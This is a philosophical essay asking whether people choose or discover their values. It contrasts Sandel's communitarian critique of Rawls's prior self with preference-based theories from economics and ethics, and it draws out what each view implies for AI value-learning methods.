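# Are Values Chosen or Discovered? The Communitarian Objection and Learning Human Values in AI

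## What is the difference between choosing a value and discovering one?

Philosophers disagree about how a person comes to value anything. Many economists and liberal political philosophers treat a person's values as preferences or aims that the person simply has or chooses. Communitarian philosophers, most notably Michael Sandel, replied in the 1980s that people often discover what they value by reflecting on who they already are. The dispute now has practical relevance because engineers build artificial intelligence (AI) systems that estimate what people value from what they do and say, which requires some idea of what a value is.

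A woman named Ana works overtime most Fridays, although her father cooks that evening and keeps a place for her. One winter he falls on the stairs. He recovers, but Ana gives up the Friday shift to eat with him. When a friend asks about it, she says she has found out what matters to her. The friend knows what Ana did and said, but it is less clear what happened to her values. People who agree on every outward fact can still describe it in at least four ways.

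An *end* is something a person pursues or cares about for its own sake. If Ana works overtime only for the money, overtime is not one of her ends. A *preference* is a ranking of one option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats it as a subjective comparative evaluation. If Ana prefers dinner with her father to overtime, that is her own evaluation of the two, which is different from the claim that dinner is simply better. A ranking does not include the *reasons* for it, which are considerations that count in favour of doing or wanting something. That her father eats alone is a reason for Ana to go to dinner, and it may be one even on Fridays when it does not motivate her.

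The word *value* is ambiguous. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, defines values roughly as facts about what is good or bad and about what people ought to promote. But in ordinary speech, "Ana's values" are the things Ana takes to be good or worth caring about, and would mention if asked to explain herself. The phrase is used in that ordinary sense here, which leaves open whether those things are in fact good. Gabriel makes the same distinction when he points out that an AI system could in practice only follow people's beliefs about value. Values in this sense can also differ from preferences. For example, an addict may prefer smoking to not smoking and wish he didn't have that preference.

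### Four readings of Ana's Fridays

Perhaps Ana chose a new end when she decided, after the fall, what her Fridays were for. *A Defense of 'Strong Voluntarism'* (Cohen, 1998) defends a similar view, even of family ties. Cohen imagines himself hesitating between a Volvo and a Porsche. Until he decides, it is an open question whether he is a family man or someone who lives for speed, and buying the Volvo settles it. Ana's "found out" would then be a modest way of saying "decided". Cohen thinks family ties gain from being chosen, because a person who decides to keep a relationship she could drop shows that she values it.

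Or perhaps Ana noticed a preference she already had. She took the Friday shift out of habit and never compared the two evenings, but would have picked dinner at any point if she had. The *Preferences* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a kind of gap that fits this case, where a person's ranking looks incomplete only because they have not reflected, and introspection can uncover the complete one. The entry separates such gaps from those that a person could close in several different ways, where nothing yet fixes the answer. If Ana's gap was of the second kind, she had no preference to notice.

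An economist might add that Ana learned something about her father and nothing about herself. Suppose a Friday dinner is worth 10 to her if he has few good years left and 4 if he has many, while overtime is worth 6 in either case. While she puts the chance of few good years at 10 percent, the expected value of dinner is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, so she works. After the fall she puts the chance at 60 percent, which raises the expected value to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6, so she goes. Her estimate of the chance has changed, but how much she values each outcome has not. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable preferences could explain even addiction and fashion along these lines, and economists largely stopped discussing preference change afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is more doubtful, partly because most people remember their own preferences changing. Children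 outgrow their favourite activities, for example, and it would be odd to insist that only their beliefs about those activities had changed.

On the communitarian reading, Ana discovered an end that was part of who she is. Being this man's daughter is part of the standpoint from which she ranks her other ends. Philosophers call such an end *constitutive*. Losing it would change who Ana is, whereas losing her taste for jazz would not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Communitarianism* gives love of one's mother and father as a standard example of an attachment that nobody chose, and says that losing one's deepest attachments leads to a disorientation in which a person can no longer take a stand on many significant things.

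Finally, the fall and Ana's thinking about it may have created a value that was not there before. The hospital corridor, the later talks with her father and the remark to her friend would all have contributed to it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defends a similar view about people who use AI systems, arguing that interaction constructs their preferences rather than merely revealing them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) holds more generally that people build their preferences out of reasons and values. A person can create a value in this way without choosing it, and Ana may never have decided between two ends.

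Whether Ana was making a mistake by working overtime on the Fridays before the fall depends on how she came to value dinner. If she later chose a new end, she was not mistaken, since overtime served the ends she had then. If she already preferred dinner without noticing, she was mistaken about herself and got less of what she wanted each week. If the end was constitutive, the mistake went further, because she had misjudged who she was. If the fall and her reflection made the value, she was not mistaken, because there was nothing yet for her to miss. This last case differs from the first in how much control she had. If she chose the end, she could have chosen another, but if a winter of worry formed it in her, she may have had no such option. Her record of shifts and dinners looks the same in every case.

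### Three things "discovered" can mean

Two of these readings use the word "discovered", but in different senses. The story of Ana leaves open a third sense.

A person can learn a fact about her own psychology, as when Ana finds that she prefers the dinners, or that she has been unhappy on Friday nights for a year. This is ordinary empirical knowledge, and other people can have it too. Her friend might have worked it out sooner by watching her face on Saturdays.

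Recognising an attachment that constitutes one's identity takes a different kind of evidence. Ana would have to think about her history, the people she answers to, and what she could give up and still recognise herself. Sandel's list of such attachments, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, begins with people's understanding of themselves "as members of this family or community or nation or people". A mood or a craving would not count as such an attachment, however vividly she felt it.

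"Discovered" can also mean recognising that something is worth wanting, whether or not one wants it. Charles Taylor, another of the communitarians, argued that some goods place obligations on people regardless of their preferences, and that individuals find these goods in their social world rather than invent them. If Ana made this kind of discovery, she would have learned something about what grown children and ageing parents can be to each other, rather than about herself. A brother who has no wish to visit could learn it too.

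People can make any one of these discoveries without the others. Gabriel notes that people sometimes prefer things that harm them, as in addiction, so someone may accurately report what they want and none of it may be worth having. Cohen uses the cases of a controlling mother and an abusive father to make a similar point about attachments, which can be very deep and still deserve to be broken. Conversely, Ana's brother might agree that the dinners are good without feeling drawn to them.

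Philosophers dispute whether anyone ever makes a discovery of Taylor's kind. Followers of David Hume hold that reason can show that a basic preference is inconsistent with other preferences, but not that it is a preference for the wrong thing. On their view, Ana can be wrong only about what she wants or how to get it. Gabriel lists Immanuel Kant, Derek Parfit and Amartya Sen among those who disagree and think that rationality also requires people to select valid ends. The standard example is a man who spends his life counting blades of grass and neglects his health and his friends. Even if his preferences are consistent, these philosophers would call his project irrational because the goal is worthless. Gabriel also observes that they agree much less about which ends are valid.

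### Given and chosen

The argument over the self began with John Rawls, the American political philosopher whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) asked what principles people would pick for their society if they did not know their own wants, position or idea of a good life. Rawls held that people have a supreme interest in shaping, pursuing and revising their own life plans, and that government should secure the liberties and resources they need to do so. Alasdair MacIntyre, Sandel, Taylor and Michael Walzer criticized this view, drawing mostly on Aristotle and Hegel. Others, usually critics, called them "communitarians", though they never formed a school. Some of their objections concerned method or politics, but the relevant one here is that Rawls had the wrong picture of the self. Philosophers had largely stopped arguing about this by the early 1990s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy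 suggests this was because liberal rights turned out to have plenty of support that did not depend on any theory of the self. That support does not settle the separate question of how a person comes to know her own ends.

Economists usually take preferences as *given*, meaning that their analysis starts from the preferences people have, whether those came from an advertisement, a grandmother or long reflection. This is easily confused with a view about where preferences come from. *The Constitution of the Procedural Republic* (Sandel, 1997) shows economists' approach at work in American antitrust law. Louis Brandeis, the reformer who later sat on the Supreme Court, was concerned with the kind of people an economy produces, and he wanted to break up monopolies so that citizens would keep the independence that self-government requires. Thurman Arnold, who ran federal antitrust enforcement from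 1938 and brought far more cases than anyone before him, took consumers' wants as given and aimed to lower the prices of goods such as pork chops and spectacles.

*Chosen*, on the other hand, describes how a person came to have an end. In the same lecture, Sandel describes a liberal idea of freedom as choosing one's own ends. He finds it in a 1985 opinion by Justice John Paul Stevens, who held that a religious belief earns respect when the believer has adopted it by "free and voluntary choice". Someone who was born into a faith and never thought of leaving it does not fit that description well.

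So a preference can be both given and chosen. Ana may have chosen at twenty to care about her career, but an economist who models her working hours will take that preference as given. The economist will also take as given her love for her father, which she never chose. Some of the confusion arises because "given" can also mean whatever a person finds herself with and did not choose. In that sense, only her love for her father is given. Taking preferences as given therefore doesn't commit economists to the communitarian view that people have unchosen ends or to Rawls's view that people choose their ends.

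Sandel's complaint applies to both the economist and Rawls. The economist takes a person's ends as given. In *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice*, Sandel describes Rawls's person as getting his ends by choosing them. Neither account includes a stage at which a person inquires into what her ends are and might get the answer wrong. Liberals reply that a person who can question and revise any of her ends is inquiring into them. The strength of Sandel's complaint depends largely on whether they are right.

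### What value learning has to assume

Value learning is any method by which an AI system estimates what people value in order to act on the estimate. The system never observes values directly, so it must infer them from choices, ratings, instructions and conversation, using some assumption about how these relate to what the person cares about. Suppose Ana has an AI assistant that manages her calendar, and its log shows forty Fridays of overtime followed by five dinners with her father. If she chose a new end, the forty Fridays accurately record an end she has dropped. If she had a preference she hadn't noticed, they were errors, and the assistant would have served her better by doubting them at the time. If the end was constitutive, part of who she already was, her history with her father would have been better evidence than the log. If the value was formed over the winter, the assistant's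 own prompts and reminders may have helped to form it. The log is consistent with all four accounts, so whoever designs the assistant chooses among them, knowingly or not.

Gabriel calls "value" a placeholder in this field and separates six things that a system might follow: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences (those an observer infers from behaviour), informed preferences (those the person would have if rational and well informed), interests, and values. Several of these already differed for Ana before her father fell. She told the assistant to accept the shifts, and her behaviour agreed with that instruction. But she might have wanted something else had she known how soon he would fall, and accepting the shifts may not have been good for her.

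Researchers seldom say which of these they mean. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, started from four heavily cited papers on training AI with human feedback, gathered 576 papers that cite them, and closely read the 94 that treated value alignment as a central concern. Most of the 94 do not define values and use preferences in their place. The reviewers decided to check for a definition only after a first pass, when they saw how few papers had one. The sample favours work that builds on those four papers, so it may underrepresent what philosophers and social scientists have written, but it covers much of the research that shaped current practice. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) illustrates the practical effect with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback. Raters had to consider whether each answer was helpful,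 honest and harmless, and the training then collapsed their judgements into a single reward signal that combined a rater's deep moral convictions with her passing taste in phrasing.

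## How do preference-based theories say what a person values?

The thinnest preference-based theories need only a record of what a person chose. Thicker ones depend on what she would want if she knew more and thought more clearly. Economists arrived at the thin kind by discarding psychology. Most nineteenth-century economists explained choices by how much pleasure people expected from each option. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and he proposed using rankings alone. In 1938 Paul Samuelson, then a doctoral student at Harvard, suggested defining preference by choice itself, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". Many accounts therefore present the young Samuelson as a behaviourist, but Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, argues that he was not one and that he favoured a theory of ranked preferences from about the middle of 1938.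 Most economists never adopted the definition of preference as choice, but they kept the method of inferring preferences from choices.

### Preferences inferred from choices

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the simplest definition, on which X is at least as good as Y for a person if she has chosen X from a set of options that included Y. She prefers X to Y if this holds and the reverse does not. Her choices must also be consistent. The best-known test of consistency is the weak axiom of revealed preference, which requires that a person who picks X when Y is available never rejects X in favor of Y when both are available again.

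This method has trouble with Ana's calendar because both overtime and dinner were open to her every week. If an economist pools all forty-five Fridays, each option comes out at least as good as the other, so Ana counts as indifferent between them, which nobody who knows her would believe. If he takes the Fridays one at a time, she violates the weak axiom. He could instead start a new ranking after the fall, or treat dinner with a frail father as a different option from dinner with a healthy one. Both repairs are sensible, but to choose between them he needs to know why Ana changed, which he can't learn from her choices alone.

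Reasonable people break the axiom too. The encyclopedia describes a visitor who stays at a friend's house for tea rather than go home, but leaves on his next visit when the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine. A guest named Erna politely declines the last apple in the bowl, though she would have taken it if there had also been an orange. A defender can save the axiom by describing the options more finely, so that "the last apple" and "an apple" count as different options. But if there is no limit to how finely he can describe them, no pattern of choices could break the axiom. To set a limit, he needs some idea of what matters to Erna.

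Philosophers who regard preferences as states of mind add that people have some preferences that no choice could reveal. Someone with a lottery ticket may prefer one prize to another but be unable to choose between them, and Ana would prefer that her father had never fallen. Choices also depend on beliefs, as Ana's did on what she thought about her father's health. Some philosophers reply that economists often have good reasons to leave the causes of choice unexplained. That seems right for forecasting how many people will work on Fridays, but it does not make a summary of Ana's choices an account of what she values.

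### What the utility theorem proves

A ranking does not show how much more a person wants one thing than another. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to get numbers from preferences between gambles, provided that those preferences obey four axioms:

- *Completeness*: of any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if she ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, she ranks A at least as high as C.
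- *Continuity*: if she prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B for certain.
- *Independence*: her ranking of two gambles stays the same when someone mixes the same third prize into both with the same probability.

The usual argument for transitivity concerns a stamp collector who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. A dealer can offer her three swaps in a row, after which she has the stamp she started with and thirty cents less.

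Suppose Ana ranks dinner with her ailing father first, overtime second, and an evening on a stalled train last. We set the utility of the dinner at 1 and of the train at 0. We then offer her a choice between overtime for certain and a gamble that gives her dinner with probability p and the train otherwise, and vary p until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent at p = 0.6, overtime has a utility of 0.6. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone who obeys the axioms has such utilities and ranks every gamble by its expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Ana would therefore give up overtime for a 70 percent chance of dinner and a 30 percent chance of the train, because that gamble has an expected utility of 0.7.

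The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains. Multiplying by ten gives the 10 and 6 used earlier for Ana's evenings, and adding 100 to every number would represent her preferences equally well. So it makes no sense to say that dinner is worth two-thirds more to her than overtime.

The theorem does not show that Ana has a quantity of utility in her head. Several philosophers have pointed out that the same rankings also fit a description in which she does not maximise expected utility and her degrees of belief break the laws of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* replies that the expected-utility description may still be the best explanation of her preferences, and so probably captures what she believes and wants. This is reasonable, but it needs evidence about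 Ana's psychology that the theorem does not provide.

Economists have also disagreed about whether the numbers mean anything outside gambling. In *Expected utility*, Quiggin (2002) notes that Leonard Savage warned against confusing them with the older idea of utility in riskless situations, and that Kenneth Arrow called cardinal utility under certainty "a meaningless concept". John Harsanyi, who based a utilitarian ethics on the numbers, thought they measured how much things matter to people. He reasoned that if a man pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $1,000, winning must matter to him at least a thousand times as much as losing the $5, perhaps because he badly needs a deposit for a car.

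Even if Harsanyi was right about this, the axioms contain nothing about welfare. The man who counts blades of grass satisfies all of them if he ranks his gambles consistently. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise object to AI researchers treating expected utility theory as the standard of rationality, because the theory provides no criterion for which preferences are acceptable.

### Harsanyi's true preferences

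A theory of preferences becomes a theory of welfare only if it adds the claim that a person's life goes better the more she gets of what she prefers. Few philosophers believe this of every preference. Harsanyi distinguished a person's *manifest* preferences from her *true* preferences, and held that only the true ones count towards her welfare. Manifest preferences are those her behaviour shows, and they may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are those she would have if she had all the relevant facts, always reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice.

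Harsanyi later called these actual and informed preferences in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992). In his example, Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he wrongly thinks it works better than A, but his informed preference is for A. Harsanyi also set aside *spurious* preferences, such as a compulsion to wash one's hands all day or a taste that someone has talked himself into because it is fashionable.

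On this account, Ana manifestly preferred overtime for forty weeks. If she didn't know how frail her father was, and would have chosen dinner had she known, her case is like Ron's. If she knew, but had persuaded herself that she loved the job because she saw her colleagues admire people who did, her preference for overtime was spurious. But if she knew the facts, thought hard and still wanted the shift, overtime was better for her, and Harsanyi would let no one overrule her.

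Harsanyi left true preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice out of the sum that society should promote. He argued that utilitarian ethics rests on goodwill towards others, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help that person hurt someone else. Suppose Ana goes to dinner partly to turn her father against her brother. Harsanyi would give that wish no weight in deciding what society should do. Ana still has the wish, so excluding it limits what other people owe her but doesn't settle what she values.

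### Brandt, Railton and Lewis

Harsanyi's account belongs to a large family of theories that Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces to John Stuart Mill's test, which ranks two options by the preference of someone fully acquainted with both. Sobel counts Rawls among the later supporters. These philosophers mostly agree that actual wants are a poor guide. For example, someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want it, even though they would enjoy it. The philosophers differ over how to improve on actual wants.

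Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), considered a desire *rational* if it would survive, or arise from, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person confronts the desire with relevant, available information, repeatedly, vividly and at an appropriate time. Nobody praises, scolds or rewards her during the process, because Brandt wanted only facts and logic to influence the desire. Repetition matters because people can know a fact for years without its affecting what they want. Ana knew that her father ate alone. Under Brandt's procedure, each time she was about to accept a Friday shift, she would picture in detail both her father eating alone and what the extra pay would buy. Her desire for the shift would be rational only if it persisted.

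In *Moral Realism* (1986), Railton treats the informed person as an adviser. He imagines giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete knowledge of herself and her surroundings. He then asks what this idealized person, A+, would want A to want if she found herself in A's actual position. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, that milk would make him worse and that clear fluids would help, so he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

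The question has to be about A because A+ has different needs. Ana-Plus already knows how long her father will live, so she doesn't want to ask his doctor, but she might very much want Ana to ask. If she would also want Ana to want the dinners, then they are probably good for Ana. Railton treats this advice as evidence that the dinners are good for Ana, and thinks they are made good by the facts on which the advice is based, including Ana's tastes, her capacity to acquire new ones and her circumstances. He calls these facts the *reduction basis* of the advice, and X is good for A if and only if X would satisfy an interest that such facts give her.

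Brandt and Railton give accounts of which desires are rational and what is good for someone. Lewis, in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), gives an account of values themselves. Something of the right category is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Lewis took valuing to be desiring to desire, so the addict who wishes he did not prefer smoking does not value it. The ideal condition is the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing. Ana would value Friday dinners under this condition if, after imagining years of them as fully as anyone could, she wanted to want them. Her brother might imagine them equally well and not want to want them. The dinners would then be a value for her but not for him, unless the "we" in Lewis's definition includes both of them.

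### Why these theories appeal

Harsanyi thought that only this kind of theory respects what he called preference autonomy, the principle that a person's own wants are the final test of what is good for her. In his view, to say that Ana wants something bad for her is to say that the thing she wants conflicts with her own deeper preferences. Preference-based theories also avoid an official list of goods. Harsanyi did list desires that most people share, such as those for health, friendship, knowledge and children, but he thought the desires made these things good. Creatures who could not enjoy company, for example, would gain only practical help from friendship. Preference-based theories account better than theories of pleasure for people who want real success or love and would refuse a convincing illusion of it.

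Economists were also drawn to preferences because they could observe people's choices but not their pleasure. This advantage shrinks as theories move from actual choices to what people would want under ideal conditions. An employer can look up Ana's shifts, but, as Harsanyi acknowledged, nobody can observe what she would want with full information. Railton adds that giving someone the information could change the interests being measured, and that even asking people about their preferences tends to affect their answers. According to the encyclopedia, there is no easy way to work out someone's ideally considered preferences. Some AI researchers have nonetheless proposed giving the task to a machine.

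### Acting from commitment

In *Rational Fools* (1977), Amartya Sen attacked the link between choice and welfare. He distinguished *sympathy*, where someone else's suffering makes you feel worse, from *commitment*, where it doesn't make you feel worse, but you think it is wrong and are ready to act against it. Commitment "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare" (quoted in *Amartya Sen's commitments*, 2012).

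In one of Sen's examples, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large one. When the first boy complains, the second asks which he would have taken. "The smaller one," he says. The second replies that the first has no reason to complain, since he got the smaller one. But if the first boy would have taken the small apple out of good manners, he has still lost something. Similarly, Ana may eat with her father because she promised her mother she would, and come home tired and no happier. A theory that infers welfare from choice would count the meal as a gain for her.

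Harsanyi partly answered this by giving each person two rankings, a personal one and a moral one that weighs everybody's interests equally. Only the personal one measures her welfare. Sen thought this was an improvement but wanted more structure, including rankings of a person's possible rankings. Another reply is to count only some of a person's informed desires towards her welfare, though Sobel admits that philosophers have struggled to say which ones. Neither reply defends the idea that one ranking can both explain all of Ana's choices and measure how well her life goes.

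But Sen's argument is a weaker objection to a preference-based account of what Ana values. She surely values keeping her promise to her mother, even if doing so makes her life harder, so a theory of values can include commitments that a theory of welfare must leave out.

### Preferences that adapt to circumstances

Sometimes a person wants little because little is available. Philosophers call such preferences *adaptive*. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) took its title from the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Sen gave more serious examples, such as landless labourers and dominated wives who have learned to be content with very little. Suppose Ana's employer had punished anyone who refused Friday shifts, and after some years she no longer minded them. Satisfying her preference for overtime would then reward the employer for having shaped it.

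Defenders of informed preferences can reply that this is why they idealise preferences. Ana-Plus knows how the preference arose and what free Fridays would be like, and Harsanyi would treat a preference that rests on self-deception as spurious. This reply handles many cases, but it fails when the adaptation is so deep that information no longer affects it. Brandt accepted that a desire that no facts could dislodge would count as rational. A theorist could overrule such desires by appealing to a list of things that everyone needs, but would then lose one of the main attractions of the approach. Adaptation is also not always a defect. A runner who loses a leg and comes to love swimming has adapted to what is available, and it would be insulting to tell her that she doesn't really love it.

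### Whether there is one fully informed standpoint

In the mid-1990s, David Sobel and Connie Rosati separately questioned whether Ana-Plus could exist even in principle. To compare two lives, she has to know what each is like from the inside, but some experiences exclude others. Sobel's example was the life of an Amish person who does not know what other options society offers. Someone who already knows those options cannot learn firsthand what that life is like. Ana-Plus might live each life in turn, forget it before the next and recover all the memories at the end, but the order of the lives could still affect how the memories strike her. Rosati argued that any standpoint comes with a character, which makes some features of a life vivid and others hard to appreciate. If full information changed Ana's character enough, it would also be unclear why she should defer to Ana-Plus.

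Railton anticipated part of this worry. He says that if Ana-Plus finds several sets of wants equally appealing, then several things are equally good for Ana, which is not a problem for his theory. He also says people can often tell how a person's desires would change if she learned one more fact, and suggests that a long series of such steps might lead to A+. This works only if the order of the steps makes no difference, which he calls a big "if", and Sobel and Rosati give reasons to doubt it. This hardly matters for small choices. Lonnie needs to know about dehydration, not what it is like to be a monk, and Ana could learn enough about her father's health to decide how to spend her Fridays. But the objection seems to me largely right for her choice between staying near him and building a life abroad, where there may be no single answer that full information would give her.

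### What reflection is tracking

On every informed-preference account, reflection can correct what a person wants. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asked what justifies this. Charging a watch's battery makes sense because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery could never make it wrong. Likewise, if Ana's desires make things good for her, Enoch saw no obvious reason to prefer her informed desires to the ones she has. If her informed desires are more reliable, they seem to track something that was already good. Enoch exempted theorists who openly set out to revise the ordinary idea of value. Sobel points out that this exemption covers many of the best-known defenders of informed-preference accounts, including Brandt, Railton and Lewis.

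Sobel himself answers that information gives a person a more accurate idea of what she is choosing. People who run ice cream tastings have the tasters cleanse their palates between flavours, even though they don't suppose that one flavour is the correct favourite. On this view, reflection helps Ana see what the Friday dinners would really be like, and her response then settles whether they are good for her. This explains why a false picture of the dinners should not count. It also means that if she pictured them accurately and felt nothing, she would be making no mistake.

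Other philosophers think she might be. Parfit (2001) holds that facts give people reasons, including facts they have not noticed. Someone about to jump into a canal has a reason not to if it is frozen, whether or not he has seen the ice. On such a view, the fact that her father eats alone could give Ana a reason to go even if no amount of information made her want to. Thomas Scanlon similarly argued that people desire friendship because they understand that it is good. Harsanyi replied that they learn this from experience, by finding that friends meet their needs and desires. Scanlon could accept that people find out this way and still deny that their desires make friendship good.

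Railton's position lies between these. He thinks reflection tracks something that was already there, namely facts about Ana and her situation, which would be different if she were different. This is easiest to accept for Lonnie, whose need for fluids depends on his need for health. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, considers a harder case, things that are good for a person without reference to any other interest, and argues that Railton's analysis can hardly achieve all its goals for them. If Ana cares about the dinners for their own sake, Ana-Plus cannot justify them as a means to something else and has to consider what Ana is like. But Railton's list of tastes, capacities and circumstances does not settle whether being her father's daughter is one of Ana's circumstances or part of who she is.

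## Why might a self that comes before its ends be unable to discover what it values?

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls wrote that "the self is prior to the ends which are affirmed by it" (p. 560), adding that a person has to choose even a dominant end from among many possible ones. On a natural reading, this makes being her father's daughter one of Ana's circumstances. Caring for him is an end she has, and she would be the same Ana without that end. In 1982 Sandel traced what he saw as the limits of liberalism to this idea of the person. He argued that a self of this kind could never find out what it values, because it would have nothing about itself to discover by reflecting.

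### What the prior self was for

Rawls wrote the sentence while arguing against theories, such as utilitarianism, that first define the good and then call an institution right if it promotes that good. According to Sandel (1994) in *Political Liberalism*, a review of Rawls's later book of the same name, Rawls held that the right comes before the good in two ways. Individual rights outweigh the general welfare, and the case for those rights does not depend on any particular view of a good life. The prior self supports the second claim. If people's ability to choose their ends is more fundamental to them than the ends they choose, it makes sense to work out principles of justice without looking at anyone's ends.

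This is why Rawls had people choose principles without knowing their own aims or position. He called their situation the *original position* and their ignorance the *veil of ignorance*. *John Rawls, the Conception of a Liberal Self, and the Communitarian Critique* (Mansfield, 1990) points out that they know they have some plan of life but not what is in it. So they ask for things that help with almost any plan, such as liberties, opportunities, income and a sense of their own worth.

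Outside the original position, people know what they want and have to decide how to live. Rawls identified a person's good with the plan she would choose with *deliberative rationality*, an idea he adapted from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. Suppose Ana's firm offers her a post in Lisbon. She first drops any plan that is plainly worse than another, such as one that achieves fewer of the same aims or has a smaller chance of achieving them. She then imagines carrying out each remaining plan, with all the relevant facts in view, and picks the one that best fulfils her more important desires. She can allow for how Lisbon would change what she wants, but she judges those future desires by the ones she has now. If two plans still tie, she just has to decide which she prefers.

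This puts Rawls close to the informed-preference theorists. He gave the example of a man who counts blades of grass, and he accepted the awkward result that counting grass is good for the man if he would still choose that life after careful reflection.

### Sandel's argument

Mansfield quotes the main steps of the argument from *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice*, and Matravers and Pike (2003), in *Debates in Contemporary Political Philosophy*, reprint the book's conclusion. In order, the argument runs as follows:

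1. *Ends are possessions.* Ana's devotion to her father is hers and not her brother's. It is also hers and not *her*. If she lost it, the same Ana would be there without it.
2. *The bounds of the self are therefore fixed in advance.* If no end is ever part of Ana, then gaining or losing ends can't change who she is. Something else must already have settled that.
3. *People come to have ends in one of two ways.* In *voluntarist agency*, a person chooses an end by an act of will. In *cognitive agency*, she reflects on who she is and discovers the end.
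4. *With the bounds fixed, reflection can examine only plans and wants.* Ana can ask what Lisbon would be like, what she wants and how strongly she wants it. She cannot go further and inquire into her identity, because none of her ends belongs to it.
5. *She therefore can't ask "Who am I?" in order to find out what to do.* The answer, Sandel writes, "is given in advance", so the only question left is which ends to choose.
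6. *Even the choosing turns out to be thin.* If Ana has only the strength of her desires to go on, she notes which are strongest and looks for the best means of satisfying them. Sandel calls this "less a choosing of ends than a matching of pre-existing desires" with means.

Liberals valued the prior self because it was free to choose, so the last step challenges their reason for valuing it. Sandel made a similar complaint about Rawls's original position. Behind the veil of ignorance, everyone has the same information and reasons, so they have nothing to bargain over, and what Rawls called an agreement seemed to Sandel more like a discovery.

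On Sandel's reading, Rawls's person need not be selfish. Ana may love her father, join a union and give away half her pay. Mansfield reports that Sandel allowed the Rawlsian self any interest or value, as long as it is something the self seeks and not part of what the self is. Sandel saw the idea that the self possesses its ends as Rawls's way of avoiding two bad results. Every change in Ana's situation would threaten to make her someone else if nothing separated her from her ends, and she would have no particular place in the world if nothing connected her to them.

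The two kinds of agency correct opposite problems. Sometimes an end is too remote from a person to count as hers, and she takes it up by an act of will. At other times she is so close to her ends that she can't tell herself apart from them. Ana's father, manager and brother may each expect something of her, and she may have gone along with them for so long that she no longer knows which of their demands she endorses. Sandel thinks she needs to work out who she is, since choosing another end would not help her.

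Sandel says the same about belonging to a group. Members of a choir may find it useful or be fond of it, and Rawls can explain both. But Sandel thinks some communities are so important to their members that belonging describes what they are as well as what they have. He calls this an attachment people discover, unlike a relationship they choose, such as membership in a voluntary association.

### What Sandel puts in its place

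In a later definition, quoted by a reviewer in the Mises Review, Sandel says that the unencumbered self always distinguishes between "the values I have and the person I am". It therefore cannot have constitutive ends, which are ends that are part of who someone is, and Sandel thinks that people without them would lack character. In his view, a person of character knows that she belongs to a history she did not choose and cannot control, and that this history makes some aims more fitting for her than others.

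A person with constitutive ends deliberates differently. When Ana considers Lisbon, she asks both how much she wants to go and whether going suits the person she already is. Some of her wants will then seem essential to who she is and others incidental. Sandel thinks her identity is partly open to revision. She can step back from her history to think about it, but she can never get completely outside it.

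A friend can help Ana find her good if finding it means interpreting her life. The friend may notice something she has missed, and Ana might later say that the friend knew her better than she knew herself. But if her good depended only on her own wants, Sandel argues, nobody else could know what it was, and a friend could only help her get it.

This is a good description of some friendships, but it counts less against Rawls than Sandel supposes. Deliberative rationality depends on what a plan would be like and how Ana would react to it, and other people can know these things better than she does. A friend who has lived abroad may be quite sure that Ana would hate Lisbon by February. On Rawls's account, though, the friend can criticise one of Ana's strong desires only by pointing to her other desires or to the facts. The friend can't object that the desire doesn't fit who she is, unless that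 is a claim about her other desires.

Sandel had another reason for thinking that Rawls's self was empty. Rawls argued that nobody deserves the talents she was born with, or even the character that makes her work hard, because both depend largely on luck. In the extract that Matravers and Pike reprint, Sandel reads this as the last stage in a long process of removing features from the person, in which "more becomes mine, and less remains me." In a caste society, people's birth is part of who they are. Free markets treat inherited rank as external to the person, and equal opportunity does the same for class and upbringing. Rawls treats talent, effort and even a person's idea of a good life as external too.

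But Rawls was asking what gives people a claim to a larger share of income and wealth. Someone's sense of humour can be a large part of who she is even if she doesn't deserve it and it entitles her to nothing. Sandel replies that a person can deserve something only because of a feature that truly belongs to her, so Rawls could reject desert only by denying that she has such features. Rawls had a simpler reason to reject desert. He thought that what people are due depends on the rules of just institutions and the expectations those rules create, which requires no view about which of their features are essential to them.

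### Did Rawls describe persons at all?

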